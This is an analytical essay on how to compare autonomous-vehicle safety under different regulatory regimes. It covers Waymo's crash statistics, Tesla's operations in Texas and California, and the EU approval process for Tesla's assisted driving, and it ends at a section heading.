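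Comparisons with human drivers have the same weakness. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers, and 382 when they include an estimate of unreported crashes. A robotaxi's sensors record every scrape, so a company that reports them all can look worse than human drivers, who leave many of their crashes unreported.

### One update reaches every fleet

Difference-in-differences also requires that a policy in one place not affect the comparison place. That is unlikely with software, because a company that fixes a fault found by California's DMV will probably send the repair to its cars in Texas as well. If the repair prevents 4 crashes per million miles in each state, the difference between their crash rates doesn't change, and the estimated effect of California's review is zero.

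Texas benefits from California's review, so its lenient rules look as good as California's strict ones. A stricter state can also benefit from Texas, if faults that appear in Texas traffic help the company fix its cars before they reach that state. When either happens, neither state's record shows how safe the cars would be if every state had the same rules. Crash rates in the two states could be identical even if one state's oversight had prevented most of the harm in both.

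### How many miles it takes

A comparison that avoided all these problems would still need enough crashes to compare, and the worst ones are rare. Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is *p*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To find the highest death rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

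*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

When *p* is very small, *ln(1 − p)* is very close to *−p*, so *np ≈ 3* and *p ≈ 3/n*. This is called the "rule of three". After *n* miles with no events, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in *n*. A company that completes California's 50,000 test miles without a crash has shown only that it probably crashes less than once every 17,000 miles.

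Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about twelve and a half years.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record and asks only whether the cars are no worse than people. Suppose instead that they really are 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating this with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive:

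*n = 0.872 × 10⁻⁸ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 0.872 × 10⁻⁸)]² ≈ 11.3 billion miles*

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. The difference between the two death rates is squared, so small improvements are extremely hard to prove. If the cars were 5% safer, the fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles to prove it.

Larger fleets have made part of this easier. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 275 million miles in under two years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% reduction in reported injuries takes 161 million miles, which the same fleet would drive in about 13 months, but showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take it about 76 years.

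Comparing two sets of rules is harder than comparing automated vehicles with human drivers, because both death rates are uncertain, whereas Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as a known number. If one fleet had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles under lenient rules and another had 0.872 under strict rules, each would have to drive about 26 billion miles to detect the difference by the same method. For the foreseeable future, any comparison of rules will have to use injuries and less serious crashes, which places define and record differently.

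Some safety engineers think Kalra and Paddock asked the wrong question. A December 2025 post to the engineering mailing list *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that nobody develops a vehicle without precautions that already give some reason for confidence, so the useful question is how much road miles add to that confidence. This is a fair point, and it suits a safety case, in which road driving is one kind of evidence among several. But the answer then depends on how strong the earlier evidence was, which outsiders often can't check.

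### What happened with medical devices

The closest precedent for comparing a product's record under two regulators is in medicine. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. They searched official databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

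Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. After adjusting for time, device type, regulatory pathway and company size, Hwang and colleagues found that devices approved first in the EU had alerts and recalls at 2.9 times the rate of those approved first in the United States. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

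The obvious interpretation is that the slower American review caught more faults. Devices that needed full premarket approval in the United States received it a median of 36.3 months after European approval, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, an article for heart specialists. For devices that could use a quicker American route, the gap was only a month.

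But the makers decided where to apply first. Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016) quotes the researchers' own comment that products introduced "earlier in their development cycle" were more likely to cause harm. A company might launch an early design in Europe, improve it, and take the better version to America. The group approved first in the EU also includes 103 devices that had no American approval. Some may have failed the American review, which would be a point in the review's favour, while others may have come from companies that ran out of money or never applied.

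Hwang and colleagues also counted alerts per device, not per patient, so their figures don't account for exposure. Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors hardly use some devices until trial results appear. If so, the devices approved first in Europe had fewer chances to fail than the figures suggest, and the real difference could be larger. Both regulators also required some kind of approval before sale, so the study compares stricter review with looser review and provides little evidence about self-certification.

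### What happened with ordinary cars

Europe and the United States have long had different rules for crash protection. A team led from the University of Michigan, with partners including Chalmers University in Sweden, studied whether this made one side's cars safer than the other's. It published the results in a report, *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (2015), and Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018) published a peer-reviewed version under the same title.

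Crashes in Europe and America happen on different roads at different speeds, so the researchers could not simply compare injury rates. They built one statistical model of injury risk from European crashes and another from American crashes. Both models used the same facts about each crash, such as the change in speed, the direction of impact, and the occupant's age and seat belt use. The researchers then applied both models to each set of crashes to estimate how well each region's cars would have protected people in the same crashes.

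| Set of crashes | Risk of serious injury or death, US cars | Risk, EU cars | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, US | 3.5% | 2.3% | −1.2 (−5.1 to 2.7) |
| Front and side, EU | 6.5% | 5.2% | −1.3 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Rollover, US | 7.1% | 12.8% | 5.7 (−6.4 to 17.9) |
| Rollover, EU | 6.7% | 10.3% | 3.7 (−5.5 to 12.8) |

European cars seemed to protect people better in front and side crashes, and American cars in rollovers. But every interval for these differences includes zero, so the data are also consistent with no difference or a difference in the opposite direction. Flannagan and colleagues added that drivers in one region may buy better cars than the law requires, or that makers may design for the safety ratings that buyers read. They concluded that nobody could attribute the differences to the regulations without a randomised trial.

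The safety group ETSC was less careful. It said in its *Briefing* on a proposed trade deal between the EU and the United States that a European car on American roads was 33% safer in common front and side crashes. That is roughly the relative difference between 3.5% and 2.3%, but ETSC left out the uncertainty. The carmakers' association that paid for the research wanted the EU and the United States to accept each other's cars, so there were interested parties on both sides of the argument.

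This team had medical records, reconstructed crash speeds and thousands of ordinary cars that changed little after leaving the factory. Researchers comparing automated vehicles have fewer serious crashes to analyze, and the vehicles change during the study.

### Narrower comparisons

The sceptics' case is strong against ranking whole countries. It is weaker against comparisons that hold more things constant.

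One option is to follow a single company under two sets of rules. Waymo runs much the same vehicles in California and Arizona, so comparing its crash figures by city at least removes differences between makers. California tightened its rules in April 2026, so researchers could compare how outcomes changed there with how they changed in Arizona. The best outcomes to measure would be ones that a software update wouldn't change in both states, such as how long a stuck robotaxi blocks a lane before someone moves it. Researchers would need Waymo's own records from Arizona, because only California requires companies to report those times.

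Europe may provide a similar opportunity with Tesla. EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Supervised in Europe* reports that by early May 2026 no other EU country had followed the Netherlands, although Flanders was trying to be next. If countries admit the system at different times, researchers could compare Teslas running the same approved software with similar Teslas that do not yet have it. RDW has already made a narrower comparison of this kind, using data from the most recent Tesla models without the system, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. A vote to admit the system across the EU would leave much less time for comparisons between countries.

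Sudden suspensions are useful too. If an authority stops one company overnight and lets its rivals continue, the rivals provide a comparison from the same city, weather and weeks. But authorities usually act after something has gone badly wrong, and incidents often become less frequent after an unusually bad month whatever anyone does. A study therefore needs a long record from before the suspension.

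The most promising approach may be to trace individual faults instead of comparing crash rates, recording who found each fault, whether the maker already knew, how far the vehicles had driven by then, and how long the repair took. This needs no comparison country, and it bears directly on whether a review finds faults that the maker has missed. But it depends on what companies and authorities publish. A fault that an examiner catches on a test track may stay confidential, while one that stops traffic can quickly make the news, so the published cases will tend to make review before sale look less useful than it is.

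## Crash records under strict and light rules

By June 2026, companies had reported 1,352 automated-vehicle crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the California State Assembly. California had the strictest rules and the most driving. Nobody can say how much of the difference in crashes the extra driving explains, because most of the companies don't publish their mileage. Waymo does, and it operates under both strict and light rules, so nearly everything known about crashes per mile comes from that one company.

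### The federal crash reports

These counts come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA says a crash qualifies if the automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash because its software handed over control just before impact. NHTSA wrote the order mainly to find defects, but researchers use the reports to study safety because there is no other national record.

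EHS Today explained that the original order gave a company one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or led to a tow. If the vehicle had an automated driving system, the company also had to report monthly on every other crash that caused an injury or property damage. The monthly requirement did not apply to vehicles with only driver assistance.

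An amendment relaxed these duties from 16 June 2025. According to NHTSA, companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, and several companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information. A company generally has to report a minor crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, its vehicle was the only one involved, or its vehicle struck something. For example, it must report a crash in which its robotaxi does $500 of damage to a parked car, but not one in which a driver bumps its stationary robotaxi and does the same damage.

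This reporting rule suits a regulator looking for faults in software, but no record of human driving is compiled this way. Waymo (2025) therefore stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with that of human drivers. A fall in reports after June 2025 may also reflect only the new damage threshold. Crashes with injuries or airbag deployments still count, however little damage they cause.

Each report includes a short account of the crash, but companies redact part of nearly all these accounts and sometimes the whole text. The companies also write the accounts, which affects how they read. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to decide from the accounts which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the points of contact recorded elsewhere in the report showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle. The model classified only 7 of these correctly,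 even though it was instructed to ignore fault and consider only the contact.

The order's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover mileage. Researchers who add mileage from other sources can easily end up with miles that don't match the crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for example, divided incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. The raw count rose slightly over time while the rate fell slightly, and neither trend was distinguishable from chance.

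### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark based on police reports and traffic estimates from the same areas, excluding freeways. The benchmark gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. A crash counts as an injury crash if it hurt anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

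| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% (−99% to −85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% (−85% to −77%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% (−85% to −79%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, so they reflect only random variation in Waymo's crashes. Error in the benchmark could be a larger source of uncertainty.

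The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. But it had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the benchmark. These made up almost half of its injury crashes.

In most rear-end crashes, another driver probably hit the Waymo car. Jang found that in serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, across all companies with driverless vehicles, other vehicles struck the automated vehicle about eight times as often as it struck them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one, because every such crash has one vehicle in each role. Part of the imbalance could arise if robotaxis brake harder than people expect. Jang found no sign of this in how the vehicles were moving before the impact, but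 that is weak evidence against it.

Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed study of crash rates, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reductions have stayed large while the mileage has grown almost fivefold, so rapid expansion doesn't seem to have made the cars less safe.

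Waymo has not published a separate comparison for deaths, because even 271 million miles are too few to establish a difference. The federal files for all companies contained two deaths by June 2026.

### Objections to the company's figures

Waymo's employees wrote these studies and chose the human benchmark. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with every federal report on automated driving from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates, incidents that were not crashes, and those off public roads or under manual control left 736 crashes.

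They then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22% of the crashes. This test excludes the scrapes that robotaxi companies report but most drivers don't. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Waymo had 64 crashes that met the test across 50 million driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues calculated that this rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. They counted every "maybe" against Waymo and did not adjust for crashes that human drivers failed to report, both of which made Waymo look worse. However, they took the mileage from Waymo, as anyone calculating a rate must.

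Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes in its own figures. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by almost half. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not be accurate for every city. It does not adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

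A more difficult objection is that many Waymo cars have nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who can get hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang found that 66% of serious crashes involving human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of serious driverless crashes. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and its airbag figures show almost the same reduction as its injury figures. This is good evidence for a reduction in crashes generally, but empty cars still explain part of the reduction in injuries.

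Critics also suspect that Waymo's roads are easier. IIHS excluded freeway crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, but nearly half of Waymo's remaining crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's weighting by location should remove much of this difference, but it doesn't adjust for the time of day. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, either.

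San Francisco shows most clearly how much the choice of streets matters. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's figure is still 3.6 times as high after the same adjustment. The IIHS benchmark covers Oakland and the rest of a large urban area, whereas Waymo gives the most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice is probably closer to the right one, but the result depends heavily on it. With the IIHS benchmark, adjusted for unreported crashes, Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco would shrink to about 64%.

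Insurance claims avoid some of these problems, because people who want compensation have a reason to report crashes that never reached the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies. The first, which was peer reviewed, covered 3.8 million miles and found that Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers from the same postal areas, and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles in four cities and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

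These studies count claims against Waymo, so they reflect blame more than crash records do. Teoh and colleagues thought Waymo's car was clearly not the main cause of 54 of its 64 crashes, so we would expect a larger reduction in claims than in crashes. The studies are also not independent of Waymo. But Waymo's crash reports, the IIHS analysis of them and the insurance claims depend on different assumptions, and all point to a large reduction.

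These studies all compare Waymo with human drivers as a whole, not with careful drivers alone. That is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent today, but it can't establish that Waymo meets the new UN rules' standard of a competent and careful human driver.

### Five cities under different rules

Waymo operates in Arizona, Texas and Georgia. Georgia has allowed insured driverless vehicles without a testing permit since 2017. If strict rules made an established company's cars much safer, Waymo's cars should have a better crash record in California than in these three states.

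| City | Rules | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Staged permits | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% (−93% to −87%) |
| Los Angeles | Staged permits | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% (−74% to −55%) |
| Phoenix | Declaration | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% (−78% to −62%) |
| Austin | No permit until May 2026 | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% (−92% to −71%) |
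| Atlanta | No testing permit | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% (−95% to −74%) |

The rates and mileages are Waymo's, and the intervals again treat the benchmark as exact. Together, the two Californian cities had 0.76 injury crashes per million miles, and the three cities with lighter rules had 0.57. The rate under lighter rules was about 24% lower, with a 95% interval from 44% lower to 2% higher.

The order reverses when Waymo is compared with local human drivers. It had 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in California and 77% fewer elsewhere. This depends on San Francisco's very high benchmark. If the IIHS figure replaced it, California's combined reduction would be about 65%, and the states with lighter rules would again show the larger reduction. The rate of airbag deployments, which depends less on whether anyone reports an injury, is nearly the same, at 0.30 per million miles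 in California and 0.29 elsewhere.

The IIHS results by city are no more helpful. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of all police-reportable crashes was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. For injury crashes, the reductions in the three cities with larger samples were all between 76% and 81%.

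Waymo's record therefore gives no sign that its cars crash more where the rules are light, but it can't show what effect the rules had. The largest gap in the table is between San Francisco and Los Angeles, which have the same state rules, so differences in streets and benchmarks can easily outweigh any effect of regulation. Waymo also uses essentially the same driving software everywhere, so any fix prompted by California's rules would have reached Phoenix too.

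California tightened its rules and Texas began to require authorisation only in about the last two months of the data, which further limits the comparison.

Waymo also passed every stage in California, so its record can't show how much good the state did by keeping weaker companies out. That evidence would have to come from companies that operate in states with lighter rules but have not qualified in California.

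Companies can differ greatly under the same rules. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that met the IIHS test, 32 of them in San Francisco, even though it stopped driverless service in October 2023. Waymo had 25 in San Francisco through the end of 2024. The IIHS data don't include Cruise's mileage, so these counts can't be used to compare how well the two companies drove. But they show that a state's total can be very misleading when one large company leaves partway through.

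Even a perfect measure of crashes would miss some of the harm that rules are meant to prevent. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that delays an ambulance can cause a death without a collision, and that death would not appear in its crash record.

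### Tesla in Texas and California

Tesla looks like the missing test case, because it has run robotaxis in Texas without a permit for driverless service in California. In Austin, it has carried passengers since June 2025, at first with an employee beside the empty driver's seat and later, in some cars, with no employee on board. Its rides in the San Francisco Bay Area have had a human driver because it lacked the permit. In June 2026, the California State Assembly described Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit.

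California's rules thus clearly affected Tesla's service by keeping a person at the wheel. It is unknown whether that person prevented crashes like those the Texas cars had, because there are no available figures for comparable crashes in each place or the distance each fleet drove.

The crash reports differ because the federal order sets different reporting rules for automated driving and driver assistance. The Austin cars count as automated driving, so Tesla must report even fairly minor collisions. The Californian cars use driver assistance with a human driver in charge, so Tesla must report only serious crashes. A minor collision could therefore appear in the federal files if it happened in Austin but not if it happened in San Francisco. NHTSA adds that companies have sometimes put automated driving and driver assistance in the wrong categories.

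Tesla doesn't publish its driverless mileage the way Waymo does. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash. Outsiders have had to estimate that mileage, and their conclusions depend on the estimate they choose.

Some invented figures show why the dispute is hard to settle. If Tesla reported 20 crashes and its cars had driven between 1 million and 3 million miles, they would have crashed once every 50,000 to 150,000 miles. Perhaps a fifth of those crashes would have led an ordinary driver to call the police, as in the IIHS sample, or perhaps half, since the reporting threshold is now higher. Tesla's rate of police-reportable crashes could then be between one every 100,000 miles and one every 750,000. Human drivers in Austin had one every 287,000 miles, so Tesla could be nearly three times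 as dangerous as they are or less than half as dangerous.

Such a rate might also partly measure human driving, since some of the cars had an employee on board and people may control a car remotely. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed four more crash reports for automated driving in July 2026 and classified one of them as a remote operator collision.

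A crash like that is hard to classify because the federal form doesn't distinguish a person who steers the car remotely from one who gives it advice. Jang found that companies also fill in the form's driver field differently. Waymo enters "none" for its driverless cars, whereas Cruise used to enter a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the crashes marked "none" between 2021 and 2024 gets 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

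The Cybercab would not make the comparison easier. Tesla has offered its other cars in California with an employee at the wheel, but it could not do this with the Cybercab, which has no manual controls.

### Companies without mileage, and countries without public files

Because mileage data are lacking, Jang's study compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven vehicles have, rather than how often they crash. This allows it to include every company that files federal reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share involving a single vehicle was also smaller, at between 19% and 56% of the human share, depending on how Jang defined a serious crash.

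Some other differences disappeared when examined more closely. Reversing crashes seemed to be ten times as common among serious driverless crashes as among those involving human drivers, but only because Jang had counted any crash that led to a tow as serious. Companies often tow a robotaxi that can't continue by itself, even if it is barely damaged. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

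A study of the mix of crash types can identify where software tends to fail, but it can't rank states by safety. If a company's cars had every type of crash twice as often, the mix would stay the same.

China and the EU both require companies to report crashes to the authorities, but neither appears to publish records of individual crashes, as the United States does. The official news report on Beijing's Level 3 pilot, for example, left out crashes. The Dutch authority has released some figures on Tesla's driver assistance, but those cover cars supervised by a person. Public evidence of what happens after launch is therefore scarcest in the places with the strictest requirements for approval, and no one can yet compare their crashes per mile with those of Texas or Arizona.

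Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its mileage by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. California now collects total mileage, and its crash reports will continue in the federal format even if NHTSA revokes its order. Researchers would need the same figures from a state with lighter rules to find out whether those rules let in more dangerous companies.

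## What approval review can find: Tesla's assisted driving in Europe

Tesla's assisted driving in Europe is the closest case to a natural experiment. Since April 2026, the 27 EU member states have faced the same decision on whether to allow it, with one approval file from the Netherlands to go on. They have responded at different times and in different ways. A person supervises the car throughout, so these countries' experience can't show how well the software would drive alone.

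### A rule and an exemption from it

Tesla's system doesn't fully comply with UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. The difficulty is that drivers may take their hands off the wheel while the car starts manoeuvres by itself, such as changing lanes, in cities and on rural roads as well as on motorways. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) describes this combination, which ETSC thought went beyond even the amendments to Regulation 171 then in preparation.

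Article 39 of the EU's main vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, allows exemptions for new technology that existing rules don't fit. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, the maker must show that the technology is at least as safe as current rules require. One country's authority can then approve it provisionally for that country's roads and ask the European Commission to authorise it across the EU. Meanwhile, other countries may recognise the provisional approval, but they don't have to. Ford used Article 39 for its hands-free motorway system before Tesla did.

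The Commission's decision depends on a vote by the member states in the Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the vote fails, the national approvals also lapse, after six months according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

A vote in favour would admit the product and, under Article 40 of the same law, require the Commission to start adapting the rules, in this case by proposing changes to Regulation 171. ETSC therefore regards the vote as a major policy decision. It objects that the committee meets behind closed doors, where safety groups have no formal chance to ask questions.

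### Eighteen months of testing

Over more than 18 months, staff at the Dutch authority, RDW, made over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. They also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe by cars with the system, and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its figures. RDW issued the approval on 10 April 2026.

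Even this much testing mainly finds common faults. If a fault shows up in one run in 10,000, 1,000 runs have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The 1.8 million km are also far too few to measure the death rate, and probably too few to learn much about serious injuries.

RDW sensibly compared its test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system, since both groups have similar brakes, cameras and emergency systems. But the drivers may have differed. In a European study that Tesla published in September, the company's professional test drivers drove the cars with the system, according to *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026). If professionals also drove the test cars in RDW's comparison, some of the safety that RDW attributed to the software may have come from the drivers.

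RDW's public conclusion weakened slightly. In April RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver strictly. In June it said the system was "at least as safe as" the others. Neither statement answers ETSC's question of whether the system makes people safer than they already are in a new car with automatic emergency braking. RDW does say that correct use makes "a positive contribution to road safety", but it hasn't published the evidence.

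### 24 million kilometres

For now, Tesla has to report to RDW monthly instead of yearly. By 17 June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". In late November Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who runs type approvals at RDW, said the agency had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April and was following the system almost in real time. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) pointed out that this doesn't mean there were no incidents.

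By the rule of three, 24 million km without an event shows only that the event probably happens less than once every 8 million km, or fewer than 125 times per billion km. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion km of motor traffic, so ordinary driving would lead to about 0.12 deaths on average over the same distance. A system five times as deadly would still have a 55% chance of causing no deaths.

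RDW's figure probably leaves out smaller crashes, which makes it less useful. If human drivers have one police-recorded crash every 800,000 km, they would have had about 30 over this distance. It is hard to believe that the Teslas had none, including crashes that other drivers caused. RDW's statement doesn't define "relevant", but the word probably excludes many ordinary collisions.

The distance is also ambiguous. It averages 600 km per car over about ten weeks, roughly a quarter of what a typical car drives in that time. Either RDW counted only the kilometres driven with the system switched on, or many of the cars received the system late in the period.

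### The figures Tesla showed to officials

On 15 June Reuters reported on correspondence it had obtained through public records requests. Tesla had shown officials in Sweden and the Netherlands safety statistics that independent researchers called misleading (Stan 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*). The company and its executives had claimed that its assisted driving system was up to ten times safer than a human driver. According to one slide, cars using the system went more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver.

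Schröder describes one of the flaws. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag had deployed, but compared them with all tow-away crashes in federal statistics. If half of all tow-away crashes set off an airbag, a car that crashed as often as the average would look twice as safe.

RDW replied two days later that Tesla had not supplied misleading data, supporting what the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, had said that week. RDW had relied partly on Tesla's data but also done its own tests, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Reuters and RDW could both be largely right if Tesla showed officials poor American figures and RDW based its decision on European ones. RDW had good reason to ignore the American figures, since it had already said that the American and European versions of the software were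 not comparable. Countries that had not tested the system themselves were less able to judge Tesla's claims.

Tesla's European study avoids the mismatch between versions but has other problems. Seven road safety researchers examined its methods for Reuters. Tesla compared at most a few hundred thousand miles of driving with the system to hundreds of millions of miles of manual driving. It measured hard braking, sharp cornering, and the use of horns and indicators instead of crashes. These measures are reasonable when crashes are too rare to count, but careful professionals would probably score well on them in any car. Tesla acknowledged in small print that the results did not support conclusions about cause.

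### Speeding and attention

The most effective objection was about speed. A driver could set the system to go up to 50% over the limit, or 75 km/h in a 50 zone. Nordic regulators raised this at the committee's first meeting, along with winter roads and the product's name, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*. Sweden later indicated that it might vote against the system over its handling of speed limits. The exemption requires the new technology to be at least as safe as existing rules demand, and a setting that lets the software speed for the driver is difficult to defend on those terms, although Tesla's defenders could answer that drivers can speed in any car and are legally responsible when they do.

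ETSC's concern about attention is harder to resolve. In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC (2026) argued that drivers pay less attention as a system seems more capable, but remain legally responsible for manoeuvres the car makes by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board had found on 31 March that overreliance on driver assistance contributed to two fatal crashes. ETSC accepts that driver monitoring can reduce the danger, but says there is no evidence yet that monitoring removes it.

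A review before sale is badly suited to finding out whether drivers will come to rely too much on the system. A test driver is paid to watch the road, while a customer who has used the system daily for six months without trouble may have stopped expecting any. ETSC asked RDW how it had assessed overreliance over weeks and months of use. It also asked whether the system detects a phone in a driver's hand, whether RDW had tested it at night, and whether RDW had known about two American investigations into the US version.

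ETSC wanted governments to wait for evidence from Dutch roads before recognising the approval. It also warned that Europe has no independent body like the American board to investigate crashes involving these systems. Without one, the public would depend on Tesla and the authority that approved the product to explain what went wrong.

### Twelve approvals and a delayed vote

Many governments did not wait. Lithuania and Estonia were among the first to recognise the Dutch approval, in May, and on 20 May Greece announced a bill to do the same, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*. In October Latvia became the tenth country to allow the system. By late November 12 countries allowed it, including the Netherlands, and Italy was the largest. These were not 12 separate reviews, because recognition lets a country rely on RDW's testing.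 Most of the countries that used recognition are small.

The larger countries had more bargaining power, because Tesla could hardly reach 65% of the population without them. Germany said it would support the system if Tesla changed the name and capped speeding at 10% over the limit. By 7 October, Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, was backing fast approval across the EU, and Tesla was already offering a new name (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). By 10 October, Tesla had dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe, the second time it had renamed the product (ntv, *Tesla nennt Fahrassistent nicht mehr selbstfahrend*, 2026).

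France took longer. It rejected the system in July, said in September that it would run its own tests, and announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. It has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and prompt responses to feedback from drivers there, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

If every country that has allowed the system votes for it, France and Germany would bring the total to 14, one short of the 15 required. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands have about half of the EU's population, so other countries would have to supply the rest of the 65%.

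The committee has discussed the system twice, on 5 May and 30 June, without voting. Traficom expected a vote in October, but none took place. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next meeting was moved from 1 to 7 December and then to 15 December, with no reason given. The meeting's draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote, though the committee could postpone it again. Jakobi cites a Commission letter saying that everyone involved still thought technical changes were needed to resolve safety concerns. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November.

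### What the review changed

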